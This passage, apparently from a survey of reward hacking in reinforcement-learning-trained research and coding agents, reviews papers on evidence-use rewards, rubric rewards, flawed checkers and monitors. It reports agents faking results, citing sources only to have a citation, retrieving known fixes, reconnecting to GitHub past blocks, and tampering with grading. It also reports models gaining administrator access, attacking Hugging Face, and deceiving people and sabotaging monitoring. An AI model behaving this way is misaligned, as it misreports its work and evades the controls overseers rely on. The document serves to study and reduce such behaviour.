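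The other, more direct sign is that the agent does the same thing next even when the retrieved content is changed. In an extreme version, Ma and colleagues replaced a tool's whole response with the word "content". The agent trained with DeepResearcher's method wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check. An agent trained with the team's own method noted that there was nothing relevant and tried another tool. The team says this difference was consistent, but illustrates it with only one simplified step.

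### Rewarding an agent for using evidence

Their method, Proof-of-Use, turns this test into a reward. After every tool call, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the identifiers of the items it used. A step earns +1 if the statement is well formed, consistent and cites real items, and −1 otherwise.

The software then alters the results of one step and measures how the agent's verdict changes. If the agent had called the results helpful, the software replaces the cited items with text on an unrelated topic. If the agent had called them unhelpful, the software inserts a passage, written by a language model, that looks relevant. With $q$ as the original probability of a "helpful" verdict and $q'$ as the probability after the change, the reward is

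$$R_{\text{evidence}}=\begin{cases}q-q'&\text{if the agent had called the results helpful},\\ q'-q&\text{if it had not.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the agent has a 90% probability of calling the article on Britney Spears helpful. If this falls to 20% when the software swaps in text about bridges, the reward is 0.7. If it falls only to 85%, the article's content barely affected the agent's judgment, and the reward is 0.05.

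The total reward averages the citation score, the evidence score and an answer score. Early in training, the answer score depends mostly on whether a judge model finds that the cited evidence supports the answer. As the agent improves, the score depends more on whether the answer is right. The table shows some possible totals late in training, assuming that a rollout with no tool call gets an evidence score of zero.

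| Rollout | Citations | Evidence | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, verdict depends on the evidence | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Right answer, verdict ignores the evidence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Wrong answer, verdict depends on the evidence | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Right answer from memory, no tool call | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

A well-cited wrong answer receives a higher reward than a correct answer from memory. This may suit a designer who wants researched answers, but if the goal is correct answers, the agent can hack the reward.

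The evidence test checks only the agent's verdict, not its answer, so an agent could learn to recognise whether a passage is on topic and still answer from memory. The inserted passages look relevant but need not be true, so the agent also earns a higher reward if plausible false text changes its verdict.

Proof-of-Use still produced a better agent than the retrained DeepResearcher, which had the same tools. On average over seven test sets, a judge model marked 67.4% of its answers right, compared with 60.2% for DeepResearcher, and its F1 was 57.2, compared with 52.6. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence test, because Proof-of-Use also has other new rewards and a warm start on examples written by GPT-5. But testing two steps per rollout instead of one made training steadier and raised the final score, which suggests that the test helps.

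Adding a useless tool also hurt the Proof-of-Use agent less. On a set of biomedical questions, its score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

### Rewarding citations

An agent can also use real evidence but check only part of the question. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, give an example from training with GRPO and an outcome reward. The question led through a charity, a hospital and a Canadian city to a scenic road, and asked who took over the road in the early 1970s. The agent considered Ottawa and never identified the city as Kingston, but it correctly answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission" by working from the last few clues.

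Whether this is a hack depends on the purpose of the earlier clues. If the last clues are enough to identify the road, a sensible researcher might skip the rest. But the same habit failed on a harder question about a spy who had helped a journalist research a novel. The agent settled on a well-known American journalist on little evidence, but the right answer was Australian.

The remedy is a *rubric*, a list of separate statements to check. A language model splits each question into single facts with placeholders for the unknown names. For the fragrance question, these would be "E1 is the singer behind Curious" and "E1 comes from E0", where E0 is the answer. A statement counts only if the agent's final response names everything in it, the cited pages support it, and a chain of other supported statements connects it to the answer. The rubric score $R_{\text{rubric}}$ is the share of statements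 that count, divided by the best share in the group. The full reward is

$$R=(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,R_{\text{outcome}}\,R_{\text{rubric}},$$

with $\alpha$ at 0.3. A wrong answer earns 0, a right answer with no supported statements earns 0.7, and a right answer with the best support in its group earns 1.

The team trained a 4B and a 30B model with a context limit of 64,000 tokens, then tested them with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on four difficult benchmarks.

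| Model and context at test time | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward | Outcome and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, 64,000 tokens | 22.8 | 27.8 | 32.8 |
| 4B, 128,000 tokens | 30.3 | 28.7 | 36.6 |
| 30B, 64,000 tokens | 29.3 | 35.6 | 38.2 |
| 30B, 128,000 tokens | 37.6 | 37.0 | 43.0 |

The outcome reward helped under the context limit used in training, but with a larger context both agents did worse than before reinforcement learning, by 1.6 and 0.6 points. If the designer wants accuracy with the larger context, this fits Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, though drops this small could be noise. Rollouts over the limit earned zero, which encouraged short searches and may partly explain the drops. But the rubric agents trained under the same rule and kept improving.

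The rubric also changed how agents searched. On BrowseComp questions that all the 30B agents solved, the agent satisfied 4.5 of about 10 statements before reinforcement learning. Training with the outcome reward lowered this to 4.0, while training with the rubric raised it to 5.2.

Several parts of the design are meant to block new shortcuts. The software reads at most 20 citations, so an agent can't gain by citing everything it opened. When the team removed the requirement that statements connect to the answer, the 4B agent learned to satisfy the statements with unrelated people and places, and its average fell from 36.6 to 31.9. Giving rubric credit to wrong answers as well as correct ones lowered the average to 27.1, below that of the outcome-only agent.

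The agent trained with the rubric may still take other shortcuts. It solved the spy question, and the paper presents this as a fully verified answer. One clue was that a second spy had revealed himself to a group of foreign officers. The agent wrote in its reasoning that its source described an old acquaintance instead, then added "but we can cite that". It appears to have cited the source just to have a citation, not because the source supported the clue.

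A judge model decides whether the citations support each statement, so the reward depends on the judge's accuracy. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 95.1% of 164 statements, but these came from ten rollouts by an agent that had not yet trained against it. After such training, an agent may have learned to write responses that the judge wrongly accepts.

### Rewarding faithful reasoning

A rubric checks the final response, but the reasoning before it can also ignore the evidence. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well each part of a rollout follows from the one before. On HotpotQA, Search-R1's reasoning made proper use of the latest search results only 56% of the time, according to a judge model. The figure was 24% for a version trained with an extra reward for correct formatting, although exact match was almost the same (0.436 against 0.433).

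This second agent often read its search results and issued its next query without comment. It tended to keep searching until it ran out of turns and had to answer. In one case, it wrote that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then immediately answered "Wilhelm Röntgen".

Such reasoning doesn't help anyone checking the answer, but it doesn't prove that the agent ignored the evidence. Retrieved passages stay in the context and can affect the answer whether or not the model mentions them. Altering the evidence, as Ma and colleagues do, is a better way to test whether the agent used it.

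Xu, Wu and colleagues added two small rewards to exact match, one for reasoning that uses the search results (weight 0.05) and one for an answer that appears in the reasoning just before it (weight 0.02). Adding only the first worked best, raising average exact match from 0.431 to 0.447 and the faithfulness score from 0.608 to 0.697. Three repeat runs scored between 0.442 and 0.446 on exact match, so the gain in accuracy is small but fairly consistent.

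These results come from runs that introduced the new reward gradually after the first pass through the training data. When the reward applied from the start, faithfulness rose further, to 0.766, but exact match was only 0.433. The team calls this reward hacking, but the evidence is weak, because accuracy was no worse than with the outcome reward alone and the agent may just have explored less. It would be reward hacking if the reasoning only looked faithful, but the reported scores can't show whether that happened, because the same reward model trained the agents and graded their reasoning.

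The agent can game the smaller reward by writing any guess in its last block of reasoning and then repeating it as the answer. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns of a similar problem with judge models that reward good working habits. An agent could rerun the same test several times to appear to be fixing and retesting its work. In response, the paper adds a reward that can only lower the total, so the agent can't accumulate it.

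### Looking for the answer key

In March 2026, Anthropic described a model that recognised it was working on BrowseComp and looked for the benchmark's answer key. The case shows that a high score on a public benchmark may partly reflect how well a model can find the answer key. It happened during an evaluation, when no reward was there to reinforce the behaviour, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning had taught it.

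In training, the same behaviour would earn the full outcome reward, and at least 0.7 under the rubric reward of Zhang, Lv and colleagues, as any correct answer does. Coding agents have already done something similar during training. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early run in which 42.84% of the rewarded rollouts on one set of tasks had exploited existing solutions that the agent could access.

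## Reward hacking in mathematics and code, and what it teaches the model

A checker for mathematics or code can compare a number with a reference or run a program against tests. These checkers make mistakes too, although they seem more objective than a judgment of a research report, and training reinforces whatever the mistakes reward. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which can read files, run commands and sometimes reach the internet, so they have many ways to pass a test without solving the task.

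### How each checker fails

A checker makes a *false accept* when it rewards a wrong solution and a *false reject* when it gives no reward to a correct one. Suppose a problem asks for the value of 16/64. A model that crosses out the two sixes arrives at 1/4, so a checker that compares only final answers rewards an invalid method. If a model divides correctly but writes "0.25", a checker that accepts only the exact string "1/4" gives it no reward.

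| Checker | Example of a false accept | Example of a false reject |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | 1/4, from crossing out the sixes | 0.25, when the reference is 1/4 |
| Unit tests | an empty file in place of a trained model | correct text, when the tests expect a spelling mistake |
| Learned reward model | a worse answer that mentions goblins | a better answer that doesn't |
| Judge model | a web page padded with extra code | a shorter page that works as well |

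Reward models and judges usually give graded scores, so their errors are scores that are too high or too low.

The empty file is a real case from *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, by the independent researcher Kunvar Thaman. The task was to train and evaluate a small model. The checker looked for a report with three scores and a model file, but never loaded the model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up plausible scores and saved an empty file. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

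The spelling mistake comes from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team builds training tasks from real bug fixes on GitHub. Some of the original tests require details that no one could infer from the bug report, such as a spelling mistake in the expected output. Other tests check something the instructions don't mention.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. The reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models learned to mention them. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of those answers, which spread the behavior.

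When the Qwen team used judge models to grade web pages from their source code and screenshots, the models in training learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. The team then built a judge that plans a series of clicks and keystrokes, runs them in a real browser and grades what happens. Training with this judge produced better pages, and their length stayed stable.

A judge can also look more accurate than it is. The team's screenshot judges ranked eight models much as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But on 15,698 direct comparisons between two models' pages, the judges agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, which is barely better than chance if a tie counts as a third possible verdict. Averaging over hundreds of pages hides these errors in the rankings, but they matter for GRPO because it compares individual outputs for the same task.

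In mathematics, a formal proof checker can verify every step, so it would catch the crossed-out sixes. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

### How training amplifies a rare mistake

Crossing out matching digits works for only four two-digit fractions, so a model trained on a variety of fractions would soon stop doing it. A mistake that the model can exploit on many tasks is much more dangerous. So the share of solutions that a checker grades wrongly before training is a poor guide to how much damage the checker's mistakes will do.

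A simplified calculation shows how a rare hack can spread. Suppose an agent hacks in 1% of its attempts at a task, and the hack always passes. Each round of training doubles the odds of every rewarded attempt relative to a failed one, whether or not the agent did the work. After ten rounds, the rates are as follows.

| Task | Honest success, before and after | Hacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
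| Easy | 90% → 99% | 1% → 1% |
| Hard | 2% → 65% | 1% → 32% |
| Too hard to solve honestly | 0% → 0% | 1% → 91% |

In this example, training never favours the hack over an honest solution. The hack still spreads on the harder tasks because it replaces attempts that used to fail, and there are few honest successes to compete with it.

Real training is less predictable. A hack this rare is missing from most groups of eight attempts, so it could disappear before training reinforces it. But if it appears and the other seven attempts fail, GRPO gives it a large advantage. Training on any software repository can also reinforce a hack that works in all of them, while each honest fix is different.

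False rejects are usually less harmful, because a model can learn to write "1/4" instead of "0.25". But if the tests reject every correct fix, only hacks can earn a reward. *The Verification Horizon* reports that faulty tasks were much more common among those the model never solved. The team built a judge to find tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. Removing these tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. It probably also removed some opportunities for hacking, though the team didn't test this.

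### Agents that looked up the fix

To turn a real bug fix into a training task, developers restore the software to its state before the fix and give the agent the bug report. The original fix is usually still on the internet, and sometimes in the repository's own history. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a model that became more likely to look at changes made after the restored state as training went on. The team measured this by counting commands that list the whole history. The count can include innocent uses, since programmers often consult a project's history.

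*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) found that deleting later changes from a repository wasn't enough to keep agents from retrieving them. The Qwen team had also removed the links to each repository's online copy, but later in training, agents began to reconnect to GitHub, download the repository again or fetch its history by other means.

The team blocked any command that contained both a repository link and a keyword for network access, and told the agent why. Cutting off the internet would also have stopped agents from reading documentation and installing packages. Agents trained without the block increasingly learned to retrieve the real fix. When the team trained with the block, the average number of turns per task grew from 50 to 130, and after reading a sample of rollouts, the team concluded that the block had effectively eliminated the hacking.

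The comparison is good evidence that training itself encouraged the lookups. It doesn't show how much they reduced the agent's real skill, because the unblocked agent's benchmark score counts retrieved fixes as successes. The conclusion that hacking had stopped also depends on people recognising it in the rollouts they read. A rule that looks for repository links could miss a fix contained in a newer version of a software package. *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026) describes a stricter approach that blocks both routes by isolating the agent from the network.

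Even without network access, an agent may find the solution on the machine. In the early runs of *Maco-RL*, agents copied functions from leftover build files and from a second copy of the source code. The team removed these files and also restored the original tests before grading, in case an agent had changed them.

Whether looking up a fix is cheating depends on what the designer wants, as with search agents that copy a published answer. A programmer who finds an existing fix for a bug would normally use it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) therefore ranks hacks by how far they go beyond an engineer's legitimate access. The mildest is reading later changes already present in the agent's copy of the code. This still defeats the purpose of training, because the agent will also have to fix bugs that nobody has fixed before.

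The same behaviour inflates benchmark scores. Rogero cites a June 2026 study by the coding-tool company Cursor, in which an auditor model reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution.

### The limits of coding rewards

*The Verification Horizon* argues that checking solutions has become harder than producing them. A good checker has to be practical to run at scale, close to what people want and hard to exploit. The paper argues that no existing method meets all three requirements. Unit tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only part of what people want. Judge models can cover more but are easier to fool, and human experts are too slow.

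Users know best whether an agent did what they wanted, but they don't often say so clearly. The team classified 535,737 exchanges between its company's engineers and a coding assistant. Of the engineers' messages after the opening requests, 3.5% were positive, 20.0% were negative and the rest were neutral. Some of the criticism was unfair, so the team had a judge record whether each complaint was reasonable.

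The paper's main experiment on hacking compared training the Qwen-Turbo model with and without a monitor. The monitor checks the agent's commands, network use and edits for suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix. Training then penalizes the tokens involved. After each stage of training, another agent reviews recent rollouts for new kinds of hacks and adds them to the list of patterns.

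The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The first row is the sum of the next two.

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without a flagged hack | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged hack | 28.6% | 0.6% |

An ordinary benchmark would rank the unmonitored agent nearly eight points higher, although far fewer of its successes were free of flagged hacks.

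Training and measurement used the same monitor, so the drop to 0.6% shows that the agent stopped doing what the monitor detects, but not that it stopped hacking. The gain in honest performance is also uncertain, because the unmonitored agent might have solved some of the flagged tasks without its shortcut. A fairer test would run both agents in an environment where they can't look anything up.

The team concludes that training on an imperfect reward inevitably leads to hacking, and that checkers must keep changing as models improve. The claim about checkers has better support, since the team had to keep adding new patterns. For the claim that hacking is inevitable, the paper cites Skalse and colleagues, but their theorem shows only that hacking is possible with nearly any imperfect reward. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can decide a nontrivial property of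 behaviour for every possible program, but this doesn't rule out checking a particular program.

### Which models hack, and on which tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares 13 models on tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up code. The tasks contain shortcuts common in real benchmarks, such as grading files the agent can read. A hidden grader checks whether the work is correct, and fixed rules separately search the agent's logs for exploits, so a run can be marked as both correct and exploitative.

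Each task has a standard and a hard version. The hard version has the same shortcuts but takes more work to solve honestly. Successful honest runs have a median of 23 tool calls on the hard version and 12 on the standard one. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Task success | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
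| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The two DeepSeek models started from the same base model. V3 then went through mostly supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went through reinforcement learning alone. The difference between them must therefore come from this later training, but it could reflect R1-Zero's lack of supervised fine-tuning as well as its reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5, whose training also included reinforcement learning, had the highest success rate and no exploits on standard tasks, so strong performance doesn't require hacking.

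All 13 models used exploits more often on the hard tasks. This fits the idea that agents hack more when honest work becomes difficult, though the increases for the two Claude 4.5 models were too small to be reliable individually. When tasks were linked in a chain, exploits jumped at a length of five, the first length at which agents had to produce something they couldn't check themselves.

The paper's exploit rates for DeepSeek-V3, 0.4% to 0.8% for each type of task, should be read with caution. They can't be simple shares of the runs, because each type had roughly 70 scored runs and a single exploit would be about 1.5%. This discrepancy is much too small to explain the gap between V3 and R1-Zero.

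The rules also count some debatable cases. In one, o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. It noticed an index file in a nearby folder and copied the entries from there. The file belonged to the grader, but the instructions didn't mention it or forbid using it, and a sensible person might have used it too.

Hacking rates depend heavily on the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted obvious shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks, and its judges found hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents. The agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid.

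Studies also disagree on whether stronger models hack more than weaker ones. Among those Rogero reviews, *ImpossibleBench* found that more capable models generally hack more, except for Claude models. Cursor found the same general trend, but with GPT models as the exception, while *SpecBench* found that more capable models hack less. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any public model it had tested.

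A low cheating rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a new benchmark, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But in one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a sentence that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and its author calls it very tentative, but it is a good reason not to treat a lower rate on a benchmark as proof that a model hacks less in ordinary use.

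### From one exploit to wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also learn something more general. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a model about possible hacks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew it could exploit.

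The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. According to Rogero, it became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human preferences removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in chats could have missed the problem.

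The study shows that hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in normal training. The team chose environments that were easy to exploit and told the model about the exploits in advance. A model that finds a few hacks by chance while solving many other tasks honestly may learn something different.

The effect can also occur without reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cites work by Taylor and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on examples of harmless hacks. The models then hacked in new settings and sometimes showed unrelated harmful behaviour.

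Rogero also describes an incident that happened outside any experiment. For more than two months in 2026, OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator access. OpenAI discovered this in early July, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Days later, the models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. Rogero argues that training had reinforced the earlier exploits. This is plausible, but without a comparison run nobody can say how much the training contributed.

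### Learning what the grader wants

A model might learn a particular hack without any concept of a grader. It might also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. This second tendency, *reward-seeking*, is hard to detect because the model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure reward-seeking by changing what a model believes. They fine-tune two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then take the same test, and the difference in their behaviour shows whose preferences they follow.

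Apollo Research and OpenAI left these claims out of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested. In one example, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

They applied the method to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

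| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The documents therefore changed its behaviour mainly when they said the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

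Another possible explanation is that later versions simply learn more from documents. The team tested this with harmless coding-style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, across 14 coding evaluations. The tendency to follow the grader over users or developers grew during training. When the documents described conflicting preferences from two other authorities, the tendency to follow one over the other changed little. This makes the alternative explanation less likely, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

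Training a model to hack had a similar effect. The team tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On average, changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These results come from one open model and one series of o3 versions that differ from the o3 OpenAI released. Safety training might reduce reward-seeking, but it might also teach the model what graders reward in safety tests. Højmark and colleagues point out that these outcomes would be hard to tell apart with ordinary tests of behaviour.

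*Physics of RL* offers a possible reason why reward-seeking grows. In its mathematical toy model, reward-seeking is more likely to become dominant when the training tasks are more varied, and with enough variety this can happen even if it is rare at first. A trick that works on one kind of task is reinforced only there, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced on every kind. This is troubling because developers often add variety to stop models from relying on narrow tricks. However, the argument remains a hypothesis for large models.

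### Measuring which traits training favours

Developers want to know which parts of training make a bad trait more common while they can still change them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for this, Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that training puts on a trait, so researchers can test explanations they had mostly debated in words. Apollo and its co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research report checking the framework on several training pipelines. They published it on 3 December 2026, so other teams have had little time to test it.

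A standard result from probability shows what the simplest kind of pressure looks like. Suppose a share $f$ of rollouts has some trait, and training multiplies the probability of each rollout by $e^{\eta R}$, where $R$ is its reward and $\eta$ is a small step size. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, the share changes by about

$$\Delta f\approx\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(T,R)=\eta f\,(\bar R_T-\bar R),$$

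where $T$ is 1 for rollouts with the trait and 0 for the rest, $\bar R_T$ is the average reward of rollouts with the trait, and $\bar R$ is the average over all rollouts. A trait spreads if it tends to occur in rollouts that earn more than average.

*The Verification Horizon* gives the numbers for several suspicious behaviours in Qwen-Turbo's rollouts, which passed the tests 60.0% of the time overall.

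| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate | Predicted change, in units of $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a solution | 4.3% | 72.3% | +0.5 points |
| Looking up an external fix | 7.0% | 61.7% | +0.1 points |
| Tampering with the grading software | 8.3% | 41.5% | −1.5 points |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | −2.5 points |

Based on these figures, training should make retrieving solutions more common and tampering less common. The Qwen team similarly concludes that its safeguards removed much of the benefit of tampering.

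However, agents may tamper mostly when they are stuck on a difficult task. Tampering could then have a low pass rate overall and still improve the chance of passing the tasks where it occurs. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it could reinforce tampering even though these combined figures predict a decline. The formula also leaves out the effect of one trait on another. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the wider misbehaviour became more common without being rewarded itself.

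### Harder checkers and clearer instructions

The most direct remedy is to make hacks fail, so that training does not reinforce them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested a combination of measures, including restricted access to files, protected grading code and separate checks on each step. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). The size of the reduction is uncertain, because the exploit rates the paper lists for the 13 models average 4.6%, not 6.5%. The rules for detecting exploits could also have missed new kinds.

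Developers can't foresee every weakness. *MiMo-V2.6* reports many ways to exploit its coding environments that had not appeared during training and that the team's clean-up had not covered. Making checkers harder to exploit is still the best first step, since it also makes the reward a better measure of the task.

Telling an agent not to cheat is much less effective. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts about valid methods reduced hacking by only 6.2 percentage points. Rogero reproduces results from METR in which a model hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer intended. These differences may be noise, since all of METR's figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests as few as 20 runs per prompt, but none of the prompts came close to stopping the hacking.

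### Penalties, permission and removable parameters

When hacks still succeed, developers can penalize the ones they detect, as the Qwen team does with its monitor. Such penalties can favour undetected hacks, because those still earn the full reward. The Qwen team tries to catch these by reviewing new rollouts and updating the monitor, so the result depends on how good the reviewers are.

*Inoculation prompting* changes what the model learns from hacking instead of trying to prevent the hacking. The training prompt says that hacking is acceptable, so a model that hacks is following instructions. Developers leave this permission out when they deploy the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the method greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour.

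This result also helps explain why hacking generalises. The effect seems to depend on whether the model learns to hack against its instructions or in line with them, because permission shouldn't matter if the behaviour itself were the problem. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that the method lets a model with good motives earn nearly as much reward as one that aims only for a high score, so training is less likely to replace those motives.

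However, the policy gradient makes hacking more likely after a prompt that permits it, and some of this increase can carry over to similar prompts that don't. The model also uses its attempts to hack instead of learning the real task. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why the method works, that later research has found gaps in it, and that its developers recommend it only alongside other safeguards.

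GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning) stores what the model learns from hacks in parameters that developers can remove. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) add a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, to the model before training. When a monitor flags a rollout as a hack, the update changes only the adapter, which they remove after training. Flagging a rollout doesn't change its reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding a hack.

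Removing the adapter can also prevent hacks that the monitor missed, even though these hacks can still update the rest of the model. This is probably because different hacks have a lot in common. Once the adapter has made hacking probable, another successful hack produces only a small update, so the other parameters learn less from it. The protection should be weaker if the missed hacks have little in common with the detected ones.

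*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) presents GRAFT and covers reinforcement learning with models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters. When penalties taught models to hack without detection, removing the adapter reduced or stopped the hacking and kept the improvement on the intended task. The team also trained Qwen3-32B to imitate rollouts from stronger models, some of which contained hacks, without teaching it to hack. Because this larger test used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, it doesn't show that GRAFT would work on a large agent that discovers new hacks as it trains.
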